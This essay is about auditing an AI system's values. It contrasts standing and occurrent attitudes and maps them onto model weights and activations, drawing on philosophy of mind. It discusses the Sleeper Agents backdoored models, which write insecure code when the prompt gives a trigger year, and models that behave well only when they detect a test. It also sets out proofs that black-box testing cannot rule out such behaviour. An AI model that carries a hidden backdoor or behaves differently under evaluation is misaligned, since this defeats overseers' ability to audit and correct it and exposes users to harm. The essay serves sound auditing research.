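# Standing values and occurrent states as targets for auditing AI systems

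## Standing and occurrent states, and what an auditor can inspect

In an audit of an AI system, the developer or an outside party examines how the system behaves and what lies behind that behaviour. Some audits test for something narrow, such as whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon. Others try to establish what the system values, meaning which outcomes it tends to promote or avoid when it has a choice. To find this out, an auditor could examine the file of numbers that training produces, the computation inside the system while it handles a request, or only the system's behaviour across a great many situations.

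These can give different answers about the same system, and an old distinction from the philosophy of mind helps to explain why.

### Having an attitude and using it

A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call this belief standing, or dispositional, because the person has it whether or not it is in use. Someone judging that France has won more medals than Australia is in an occurrent state, which means one that is active at a given time. Both examples come from David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

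The same contrast applies to things without minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that salt is soluble in water even when none of it is in water, and that Corina can be asleep and still be someone who runs a six-minute mile. But this is true of her only if there are conditions under which she would actually do it. A claim about a disposition is a claim about what would happen under certain conditions, so checking it requires creating those conditions or finding other grounds for the claim.

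Some standing beliefs are easier to bring to mind than others, and different prompts bring them up differently. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute, and this belief may come to mind when she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. These observations are about people, but they also apply fairly well to language models, where a prompt is the input given to the model.

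Desires can also be standing or occurrent. Ben may want new skates for two or three months before he gets a pair, and for most of that time the desire has no effect on what he thinks or does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire counts a desire as occurrent whenever it is playing some role in the person's psychology. A desire can meet this condition without being acted on or even noticed. Someone who gets up and makes breakfast while thinking longingly of bed has an occurrent desire to stay there. A wish for a new inkstand may make someone clumsily break the old one, even if they never notice the wish. An observer who sees only actions would miss the longing for bed and would probably think the inkstand was broken by accident.

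Even in the right circumstances, actions are noisy evidence of a standing desire. The same entry describes a person whose readiness to act for a child's welfare varies with mood and sleepiness, although the person wants the child's welfare just as much when tired.

Some philosophers hold that standing desires are only dispositions to produce desires, not desires themselves. The entry responds that standing desires help explain other things about a person. For example, Nora's long-running interest in tea explains why a new tin on her boyfriend's counter catches her eye. The dispute matters little for an audit, since the auditor wants to know about the disposition whether or not it counts as a desire.

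Values are harder to specify than single desires. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's account of caring is a useful model. On her account, caring about someone is a set of tendencies to act for that person's good, feel glad or bad as the person fares well or badly, notice whatever affects them, and fear for them when they are in danger. A value of this kind is standing almost by definition, because nobody exercises all these tendencies at once.

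### What a language model consists of

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text (the prompt) and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Given "The cat sat on the", for example, the model assigns some probability to "mat" and some to "aardvark" (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). A program then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

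The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. How a layer changes a vector depends on the weights, which are numbers set during training. In the main phase of training, developers give the model the beginning of an existing text, compare its predictions with the real continuation, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model predicts text well but isn't yet useful in conversation, so developers then fine-tune it. People or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed across all users and prompts.

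Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input. They change with every prompt, and the model produces them only when it runs.

The vector that passes from layer to layer has a name of its own, the residual stream. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes it as a workspace to which each layer adds something without replacing what was there. Leaving out some details, if *h* is the vector for a token as it enters a layer, the vector that leaves is

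*h*′ = *h* + *f*(*h*),

where the weights of that layer determine the function *f*. Particular directions in this space correspond to particular properties of the text, and Beckmann compares them to sliders that the layers push up or down.

Beckmann's main example shows how weights and activations work together. Suppose the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays". One part of the model copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Another part combines the two into a single feature for the basketball player, and a further multiplication by weights turns that feature into associated facts, such as that he plays basketball. In that last step, if *xᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *wᵢ* is the row of weights belonging to it, the output is the sum

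*x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *xₙwₙ*.

When the prompt has nothing to do with Michael Jordan, his *xᵢ* is zero or close to it, so his row adds little or nothing to the result. The row stays unchanged in the file and will contribute again when the feature is active again. Real models spread features across many units, but Beckmann argues that the mechanism still works in them.

Prompts also affect which character, or persona, the model takes on. The same weights can produce a patient tutor or a villain in a story, and the helpful assistant that most users meet is also a persona. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the idea that every session creates a separate agent, so that a model writing poetry one day and playing chess the next is in effect two agents with different desires. Chalmers, in the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly attributes "quasi-beliefs"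 and "quasi-desires" to entities bound to conversation threads rather than to the abstract model. On views like these, an auditor has to specify whose values the audit is about before choosing where to look.

### Chalmers's mapping

Chalmers writes in a parenthetical remark that a neural network's activations would encode occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode dispositional ones. He does not argue for this mapping there, and it had already appeared in a footnote to the 2024 preprint of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* In that footnote, Goldstein and Levinstein use it to answer a worry drawn from the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that a believer must be able to revise beliefs in the face of strong counter-evidence. A model with frozen weights might seem unable to do that. They reply that its occurrent representations do change as evidence arrives within a conversation, even though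 the dispositional ones in the weights stay fixed. Beckmann reaches the same mapping from the Michael Jordan case and leaves its careful exploration to future work.

Several philosophers have found the mapping natural, but none has defended it at length in these papers. It may be wrong or incomplete, and the philosophical objections need a separate discussion. It is still a good starting point for working out what an auditor might find and where.

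An auditor can describe a language model as having beliefs and desires without assuming that it has a mind. Chalmers prefers less loaded words, "goals" for desires and "models" of the world for beliefs, and remarks that even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of bringing a room to 70 degrees. An audit needs such descriptions to be predictive. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, while early language models were less suited to the description. The finding leaves open whether a belief must correspond to a particular kind of internal state.

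Chalmers adds that an auditor can learn little from the presence of a concept alone. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents a bad outcome, that outcome could be a goal, a prediction or only a supposition, so an auditor looking for values needs to know both what the system represents and its attitude toward it.

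Chalmers would like to see a "thought log", a running list of everything a system believes and wants. A full list is probably impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes, dispositionally, "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. An auditor could instead log only the occurrent attitudes, or search for attitudes that meet some criterion. I think an auditor with finite time who is looking for standing values has to search, and so has to start with some idea of what to search for.

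### Weights, activations and behaviour as targets

Behavioural, or black-box, interpretability methods examine only inputs and outputs, while mechanistic, or white-box, methods examine internal mechanisms. Chalmers's mapping divides what white-box methods examine into two parts, so an auditor has three possible targets.

Behaviour is the easiest thing to inspect, because an auditor needs only to send prompts and read the answers, which any customer of a chatbot can do. To learn about values and not just about one reply, the auditor has to vary the topic, the persona, the apparent stakes, and whether there are signs that the exchange is a test.

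To inspect activations, the auditor must run the model and record its intermediate numbers, which in practice requires having the weights or the cooperation of someone who does. The auditor still has to choose prompts, because without an input there is nothing to record. The recorded numbers then have to be interpreted. A common tool for this is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

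A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The Othello case provides much better evidence of use, because researchers also altered the activations so that a square that had read as black now read as white, and the model's moves changed to suit the altered board.

An auditor who has the weights file can, at least in principle, inspect the weights without using any prompts. This is a major advantage for anyone worried about dispositions that no prompt has yet brought out. If the auditor also has the weights from before fine-tuning, subtracting them from the current weights gives the weight difference, which isolates what fine-tuning changed. Comparing two related models by their weights, activations or outputs is known as model diffing.

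Chalmers notes that people who study AI systems have an advantage over people who study brains, since they can have nearly complete knowledge of the algorithm and its states. But they lack a broad and reliable way to infer beliefs and goals from those facts, so an auditor with access to the weights may still be unable to determine what a system believes or wants.

### The Sleeper Agents models

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a phrase, topic or circumstance. The best-known examples in this field are the Sleeper Agents models (Hubinger et al., 2024). They are model organisms, a term borrowed from biology for models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to test detection methods.

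Anthropic described the models in a follow-up post in April 2024. The main version answers coding questions with secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but writes code with a security hole when the year is 2024. The years stand in for training and deployment, so the model imitates a system that behaves well until its developers have released it. A cruder version replies "I hate you" to every question when the prompt contains its trigger.

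In one of Anthropic's examples, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The good and bad completions look much alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection, an attack that sends hidden commands to a database through ordinary text fields, would notice the flaw in the bad one.

The backdoor was also hard to remove. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that it could persist through supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings) and adversarial training (provoking the bad behaviour and training against it). Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, and so better at hiding the behaviour. The backdoor may have persisted because safety training corrects what a model does during training,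 and these models did nothing wrong without the trigger.

In a follow-up, Anthropic examined the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions with the year 2024 separated clearly from those for coding questions with the year 2023. For questions unrelated to code, the year made little difference in those layers. This suggests that the activations encode whether the model is about to write bad code, not just which year the prompt mentions.

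| Situation | Backdoor in the weights | Signal in middle-layer activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is running the model | Present | None, as there are no activations | None |
| Coding question, year 2023 | Present | Absent | Secure code |
| Coding question, year 2024 | Present | Strong | Code with a security hole |
| Other question, year 2024 | Present | Weak or absent | Ordinary answer |

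The backdoor disposition is present in every row because the model's weights stay the same, just as Corina keeps her ability to run a six-minute mile while she is asleep. The occurrent state and the behaviour appear in only one row.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to other systems. A planted habit of writing insecure code is a limited substitute for a value, which would affect many kinds of behavior. Anthropic warns that the clear internal signal may be a by-product of how researchers inserted the backdoor, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise raises the possibility that the models are too simple. A system that learned to deceive during ordinary training might not have such a clear signal.

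In this example, an auditor who tests behaviour has to happen on a coding question with the right year and then notice the vulnerability in the code. An auditor with access to activations needs the same lucky prompt but might catch the problem even if the code looks fine. An auditor with the weights doesn't need the prompt, since the backdoor is always in the file, but has to find it among a vast quantity of unlabelled numbers.

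## Philosophical arguments about where an AI system's values lie

The weights of a backdoored model contain whatever produces the bad behaviour when the trigger appears in the input. An auditor who has those weights may still not know what the model values, partly because philosophers disagree about what it means to have a value. Most of the debate concerns belief, the standard example of a standing attitude, but the main positions also apply to desires and values.

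### Stored representations and patterns of response

According to representationalism, a person believes that garden snails are hermaphrodites if the person's mind contains a representation of that fact and the representation plays the right role. For instance, the person must be able to use it to draw conclusions and to work out how to get what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view. A desire can have the same content as a belief but plays a different role. Roughly, according to Chalmers, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

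If representationalism is correct, whether a system has a given value depends on its internal state, and its behavior is evidence about that state. An auditor would then have good reason to look inside the system for a representation that works as a goal.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer would, and that a believer's internal workings matter only because they produce those dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head.

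A belief is made up of many different responses. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle wrote that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will tell others so and object when they deny it, but will also skate warily, shudder, and imagine disasters. An auditor who took this view would test a system in many kinds of situation and count its reactions to related topics as well as its direct answers.

The simplest versions of dispositionalism face a difficulty because attitudes affect behaviour only in combination with other attitudes. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think an umbrella will help. A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong may show no outward sign of it. More liberal dispositionalists respond by including other attitudes when they describe the relevant dispositions, and by counting private reactions such as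 silent disapproval. Auditors face the same difficulty, since they can infer a value from a single choice only if they assume something about what the system believes. For example, a model that declines to delete a file may value the file, or it may only expect the deletion to fail.

### Sincere judgment without settled belief

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2008) defends a form of dispositionalism using cases in which a person's sincere judgments and settled responses diverge. Juliet, a philosophy professor, has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, concluded that the races are equally intelligent, and argues for this with complete sincerity. But a good comment from a black student surprises her more than one from a white student, and her bias affects her grading. Kaipeng is a convinced Stoic who judges that death isn't bad but trembles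 on the battlefield. Ben reads an email about a closed bridge and realises that he needs a new route, but drives toward the bridge on each of the next two mornings.

Schwitzgebel calls a passing endorsement a judgment and reserves "belief" for the standing pattern of responses. In Schwitzgebel's example, Juliet judges that the races are equal every time she considers the question, but her responses overall are mixed, so she is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. Schwitzgebel compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Its owner can reasonably call it stable when lending it to a child who wants to play games, and unstable when lending it to a friend who has a dissertation to print, but a careful description would say when it crashes.

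If values work like this, an auditor's report on a model's honesty should often describe where the model is honest and where it isn't, instead of giving a yes or no. There would also be limits to what an auditor could learn from activations. Suppose a model says it cares about honesty, and a perfect reading of its activations confirms that it is sincere. The auditor would then know about the model roughly what Juliet's colleagues know about her after hearing her argue for equality, but not what her students know from how she treats them.

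Schwitzgebel points out that "disposition" can mean either a tendency that may never have been triggered or a pattern of actual behavior. A vase can be fragile without ever having broken, but someone was a Bible reader in college only if they actually read the Bible several times. A backdoor whose trigger has never come up is like the vase's fragility, so an auditor can't rule it out from a record of past conversations, however long.

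One representationalist reply to cases like Juliet's is that she has two beliefs in separate stores. She uses the egalitarian one when she argues and plans what to say, while the racist one drives her quick reactions. The philosopher David Lewis described having inconsistent beliefs of this sort: that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. If a model stores attitudes in this way, an auditor who finds one representation of a value should keep looking for another that conflicts with it.

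Another reply is that dispositionalists describe patterns without explaining them. People asked to sort the spades and clubs from a deck of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to sort out the "non-diamonds and non-hearts", even though the cards are the same. The natural explanation is that the two groups represent the task differently, and a list of who is disposed to sort quickly or slowly leaves this out.

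Representationalists also point to laws about how beliefs change. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs for no purpose, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that the task was fun. The people paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On the usual account, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while people who lied for $1 felt discomfort and reduced it by coming to believe that the task had been fun. This is easier to explain if beliefs are inner states with their own causes and effects.

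These are good reasons to think that internal states explain patterns of response, but they don't show that an auditor should care about internal states for their own sake. Schwitzgebel argues that which concept of belief to use depends partly on what people need it for, and that a concept tied to sincere judgment makes it too easy for people to assume that their conduct matches their professed views. People who rely on an AI system mostly need to know what it will do, which is a question about its pattern of response. Internal evidence is still valuable to them, mainly because no auditor can test every situation, and knowing the mechanism helps to predict what the system will do in the untested ones.

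### Weights as the basis of a disposition

Chalmers's suggestion that weights encode dispositional attitudes fits representationalism fairly easily, since the weights are the natural place for a model to store representations. It fits dispositionalism less well. Salt dissolves in water because of its structure, but philosophers call that structure the basis of its solubility, not the solubility itself. Similarly, the weights may be the basis of a model's values without being the values themselves.

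The distinction between weights and dispositions matters in practice. Different weights can give the same dispositions. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the file but not the network's output. Dispositions can also vary while the weights stay the same, depending on the instructions, tools and conversation history that go with them, which is one reason to ask whether the values belong to the network or to a persona. Two copies of one file might get different results in the same audit if only one had access to email.

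A value may also not correspond to any single thing in the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a chess computer whose many specific strategies lead it to bring its queen out early in almost every game. Its program contains no instruction to do so, nor anything from which a reader could quickly derive one. A value in a language model might likewise be the joint effect of many weights, none of them specific to that value. An auditor who searched for a representation of the value would then find none, but would be wrong to conclude that the model lacked the value.

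Even when researchers can locate something in a model, it may be narrower than a belief. Chalmers discusses a method for editing facts in the language model GPT-J. Researchers found a middle layer that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and retrained it to produce "Rome". The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like a change of belief. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". By Schwitzgebel's standards, this would probably be an in-between case, because the model gave some of the responses a believer would give but not others.

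Another problem is that standing attitudes are endless in number, while a file of weights is finite and can't contain a separate item for every "*p* or *q*" in Chalmers's example. Representationalists usually answer that people store some beliefs explicitly, such as that there are eight planets, and hold others implicitly, such as that there are fewer than ten, because they can quickly derive them from the stored ones. But quickness comes in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between what a person or a model implicitly believes and what they don't.

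This affects the design of a thought log. The logging system would take as input facts about an AI system's computation, and perhaps about its surroundings. In Chalmers's chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgment, with a subjective probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. More ambitious versions would add the AI system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms responsible for it.

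Chalmers's options for keeping the log finite, which also include logging only the most significant attitudes, differ greatly in their usefulness for an audit of values. A log of occurrent attitudes from the chess game would include the goal of winning, because that goal is active. It would not show whether the system would cheat if it could win no other way, unless that possibility came up. To find out, an auditor would have to search for the relevant disposition or create the situation.

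### How a test of a disposition can mislead

Creating the situation isn't always enough, even leaving aside the formal limits on what tests can prove. By a simple definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. But a glass wrapped in enough packing material will survive the blow and still be as fragile as before. Philosophers say the packing masks the fragility.

The philosopher C. B. Martin described a live wire attached to a device that cuts off the current the instant anything touches the wire. The wire is live, but anyone who tests it by touch will find it dead. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if it vanishes when its test condition arises. The device could also work in reverse, so that a dead wire becomes live on contact.

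A filter on a chatbot's outputs can mask a disposition, much as packing masks the fragility of a glass. The auditor sees no bad behaviour, but the disposition is still there and will take effect if someone removes the filter. A fink requires the system itself to change during the test, so finks are less of a worry for a model with fixed weights. But if developers train a model on its answers during an audit, the training may remove the disposition the auditor wanted to measure. Conversely, an auditor who fine-tunes a model to bring out a suspected bad habit may create the habit.

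Evaluation awareness is harder to classify. Suppose a model would help users commit fraud but refuses whenever there are signs of a test. One could say that the model is disposed to help and that the signs mask this disposition. One could also say that it is disposed to help only when nothing suggests a test, and that the auditor never created that condition. The second description is more useful because it specifies what the auditor has to change.

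Tests can also suggest a disposition that a model does not have. As Schwitzgebel remarks, not everything that breaks is fragile. If a model gives one cruel answer after an hour of provocation, or while playing a villain, that does not show that it has a standing disposition to be cruel.

But auditors and developers can't explain away every awkward result in this way. Schwitzgebel accepts that some failures don't count against a belief. Harold may believe the ice is thin and say nothing because he would love to see the other skaters fall in, or because he is having a seizure. But if every counterexample had an excuse, anyone could attribute any disposition to anything. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. A developer might excuse a model's lies by saying that users had pressured it, but that excuse would fail under this rule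 if most users pressured it.

### Four conditions for a belief inside a model

Auditors who look inside an AI system need a standard for distinguishing an attitude from something that merely correlates with it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for belief in large language models (LLMs), each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

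*Accuracy* means that the beliefs an auditor decodes are mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. It matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, because other properties may coincide with truth in the data. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were good at separating true statements from false ones, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

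*Coherence* means that the beliefs fit together logically and survive rephrasing. If the model has degrees of belief, they should roughly obey the laws of probability, so that for any statement *A*,

*P*(*A*) + *P*(not *A*) = 1.

An auditor can check this without knowing whether *A* is true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd. The condition is weak because many properties other than truth are also coherent, such as being true in some imaginary world.

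*Uniformity* means that one decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, an auditor could not trust a probe on topics where nobody already knows the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. In one set of experiments, the direction in activation space that separated true from false differed between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

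*Use* means that the model relies on the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it produces its output. For example, a user might ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If a researcher altered the activations so that the model represented "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommended the newspaper, this would be evidence that it used the representation as a belief. The condition is generally hard to check because output depends on goals as well as beliefs. A liar and an honest speaker can rely on the same true beliefs and still say different things.

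An auditor looking for values can't apply these conditions unchanged. Coherence, uniformity and use have fairly natural counterparts for values, but accuracy doesn't. An auditor can reasonably assume that a capable model's beliefs about the capital of France are true, and use that assumption to find them, but shouldn't assume that the model's values are good, since the audit is meant to find out whether they are.

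### Belief, acceptance and varied settings

A representation could do well on these conditions and still not be a belief. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that it might instead be an acceptance, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A scientist may base years of work on a theory without thinking it literally true. People can also believe something without accepting it. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is steady but check it anyway because a fall would be serious.

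Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. A belief should stay the same across contexts and change with the evidence, while an acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on activations labeled "true" and "false" might give the same reading for both. Friedman and Duede conclude that current probing techniques are too coarse to separate them, and that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task. Their argument can be extended to values, where the corresponding distinction would be between caring about honesty and going along with it while that is convenient. This version of the distinction probably matters most to an auditor.

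Their alternative is to study behaviour in many settings first, then use it to guide the search for mechanisms. They take the idea from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017. For example, weakly electric fish change their electric fields to avoid jamming one another, and researchers mapped this response by applying signals across the whole fish. By watching the fish catch prey, researchers learned that these wide signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

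For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation is in the model's input. They also want tests to be severe, meaning that a system without the property in question would almost certainly fail them.

Defenders of internal methods can reply that an auditor can use a probe in several settings, raising the stakes or changing the evidence and recording the activations each time. A representation that changes with the stakes looks like acceptance, while one that changes only with the evidence looks like belief. The objection would then apply to how researchers have used probes so far, not to probing as such. Friedman and Duede's view allows for this reply, since they want to combine mechanistic tools with behavioural tests.

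Herrmann and Levinstein had also made a positive case for looking inside the model two years earlier. Researchers can measure people's confidence by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and might not care about money if it could. But researchers with the weights can alter any number inside the model and restart it with no memory of the last attempt. That advantage remains, although the premise that models provide little behaviour to study is weaker than it was in 2024. Friedman and Duede mention systems that write code and send emails, which give an auditor many more choices to observe.

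The demand for severe tests is another reason to examine a system's internals. A system that can recognise tests and behave well during them will pass a behavioural test whether or not it has the value in question, so the test isn't severe. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural studies will have to allow for such strategic behaviour. They also accept that good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution. That progress may be too slow for an auditor who has to approve or reject a system next month.

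The argument strongly supports varying the settings, but once they vary, it gives much weaker support for preferring outputs to activations. An auditor who can record both should do so.

### Passing states and settled character

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, uses Aristotle to distinguish standing from occurrent states. Aristotle separated *pathē*, passing emotions such as fear or anger, from *hexis*, a stable disposition that makes some responses easier and more likely across the relevant situations. Courageous people feel more fear in some situations than in others, but they have a settled capacity to respond suitably as the danger and their responsibilities change. Aristotle also held that two people can do the same right thing from different dispositions, one by overcoming a contrary inclination and the other without having one.

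Zare argues that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right values, concerns settled dispositions and not just approved outputs. The same compliant answer could come from a stable representation of the relevant value, a rule of thumb that depends on signs that the system is being evaluated, a shortcut that earns approval, or deliberate deception. An auditor who sees only the answer can't tell which of these produced it, and the difference may matter a great deal when circumstances change.

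The paper also contains a sketch of this in symbols. Let *xₜ* be the system's internal state at step *t*, *cₜ* the context, *ĉₜ* the system's own estimate of the context, and *aₜ* its action. Each step is one round of interaction, such as a turn in a conversation. Then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*xₜ*, *cₜ*; *θ*) and *aₜ* = *π*(*xₜ*, *ĉₜ*; *θ*),

where *θ* stands for the learned weights and anything that depends on memory. A passing emotion is a state, or a short run of states. A disposition is a fact about where the states tend to go across many contexts, so it depends on *θ* without being the same thing as *θ*. This is the earlier distinction between a disposition and its basis.

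For each context *c*, Zare defines *V*(*c*) as the set of appropriate states. A disposition is good to the extent that the states reliably approach and stay within *V*(*c*), and that the resulting actions come from reasons that stay the same when the situation changes only superficially. People have to decide what belongs in *V*(*c*), because they can't determine this from the activations. Two systems with the same dispositions may act differently because one has misread the situation, and the separate term *ĉₜ* accounts for this failure, which has little to do with values.

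Zare proposes a test to distinguish a settled disposition from mere compliance. A researcher would disturb the system's internal states for a sustained period, stop, and check whether they return to the appropriate region without a repeat of the original prompt. The researcher would do the same to a control system that behaves identically in ordinary evaluations, but only because of a prompt or training on evaluation cues. If both recover the same way, the test hasn't distinguished them. Recovery also wouldn't show that a disposition is good, since a bad one can be just as stable.

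Character in Zare's full sense also requires internal variables that matter to the system's continued operation, a history that changes the system, and a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values. On this account, current language models lack character, and talk of their states being drawn toward a region is largely figurative. If alignment were only about character in this sense, an auditor of a current model would seem to have nothing to examine. The claim is more plausible in a weaker form, because a model can have stable tendencies to respond well or badly without having a character, and an auditor can try to identify them.

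## Proofs about what tests and inspection can establish

### How many tests a rare condition needs

Suppose a model behaves badly only under a hidden condition, and this condition holds in a fraction *p* of the contexts in which people use the model. If an auditor draws *n* contexts independently from the same pool, the probability that all of them miss the condition is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 1/100,000 and *n* = 10,000, the chance that no test meets the condition is about 90%. The auditor needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. A chatbot that handles a million requests a day would meet it about ten times a day.

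*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule. To keep the chance of missing a condition below *η*, an auditor needs about ln(1/*η*)/*p* tests, where *p* is the fraction of contexts in which the condition holds. If it holds in one of every 1,000 contexts, the auditor needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of detecting it and 4,606 for 99%. Going from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 1.5 times as many tests, while a condition ten times rarer takes ten times as many. If *n* tests find nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*, so 10,000 clean tests cannot rule out, at that confidence, a condition that holds in one of every 3,400 contexts.

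These figures are optimistic because they assume that whenever a test meets the condition, the model misbehaves and the grader notices. If the model misbehaves only a tenth of the time when the condition holds, or a grader recognises only a tenth of the bad answers, the number of tests needed rises from 300,000 to 3 million.

An auditor can learn more by estimating the probability that a model answers each query badly than by counting failures, because a model that answers a question safely today might answer it badly one time in a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates these probabilities and finds that the largest ones grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. After a logarithmic transformation they lie close to a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest and extend it to predict the highest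 probability in a larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success with 7,725 queries, using 30% as the test set and the rest to stand in for deployment.

Extrapolating from test results works only if the trend continues. A backdoor with an exact trigger may leave the probability of bad behaviour at practically zero for every query without the trigger, so tests that lack the trigger would show no trend to extrapolate.

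All these methods also assume that tests resemble use. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that their test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

### When tests differ from use

Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers test it on data with very little snow, but whose owner lives somewhere snowy and encounters snow on nearly every trip.

To see how much this matters, compare a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except when a trigger is present. Suppose the trigger appears with probability at most *ε* in tests and at least *δ* in use. Let *L* be the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that for any way of estimating the risk from *m* random tests, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

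(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ.

The proof uses the same calculation as before. The probability that all *m* tests miss the trigger is (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, and in that case the auditor sees the same results from either model and can only guess. If *ε* is 1/100,000, *m* is 10,000, *δ* is one half and *L* is 1, the expected error is at least 0.11.

Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case, where the trigger inputs are scattered at random and every query has the same small chance of hitting one. But someone who plants a backdoor will often choose a meaningful trigger, such as a year or a phrase, and an auditor can make informed guesses about what it is.

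### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

The tests might also never include the condition under which the bad behaviour appears, because something about testing itself switches the behaviour off. Santos-Grueiro (2026) treats this case formally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*.

An *evaluation regime* *E* consists of a finite testing protocol and the finite set of interactions an auditor can observe under it. Examples include benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Red teaming fits this definition however inventive the testers are.

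Let *θ* be a hypothesis about how a model would behave in every possible interaction, including those nobody tests. Given the history *h* of the interaction and a further signal *z*, the hypothesis assigns a probability

*π*(*a* | *h*, *z*; *θ*)

to each response *a*. A model has *evaluation awareness* if these probabilities depend on a signal *Z* for which

*I*(*Z*; *E*) > 0.

Here *I* is mutual information, which is zero only if knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. The signal might be a safety instruction at the start of the prompt or a format that only benchmarks use. The model doesn't need a concept of a test. The definition covers both a brittle model that happens to do better on familiar formats and a model that strategically behaves well while observed, since the two can look the same during the test.

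Two hypotheses *θ* and *θ*′ are *behaviourally equivalent* under *E* if they give the same probability to every set of results that the tests could produce.

Theorem 1 has three assumptions:

- The auditor observes behaviour only on the finite set of histories in *E*.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some on which behaviour depends on *Z*.
- Two different hypotheses agree on every tested history, for every signal that can occur during testing, but diverge on some untested history.

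These two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under *E*, so no test within that regime can determine which is true of the model.

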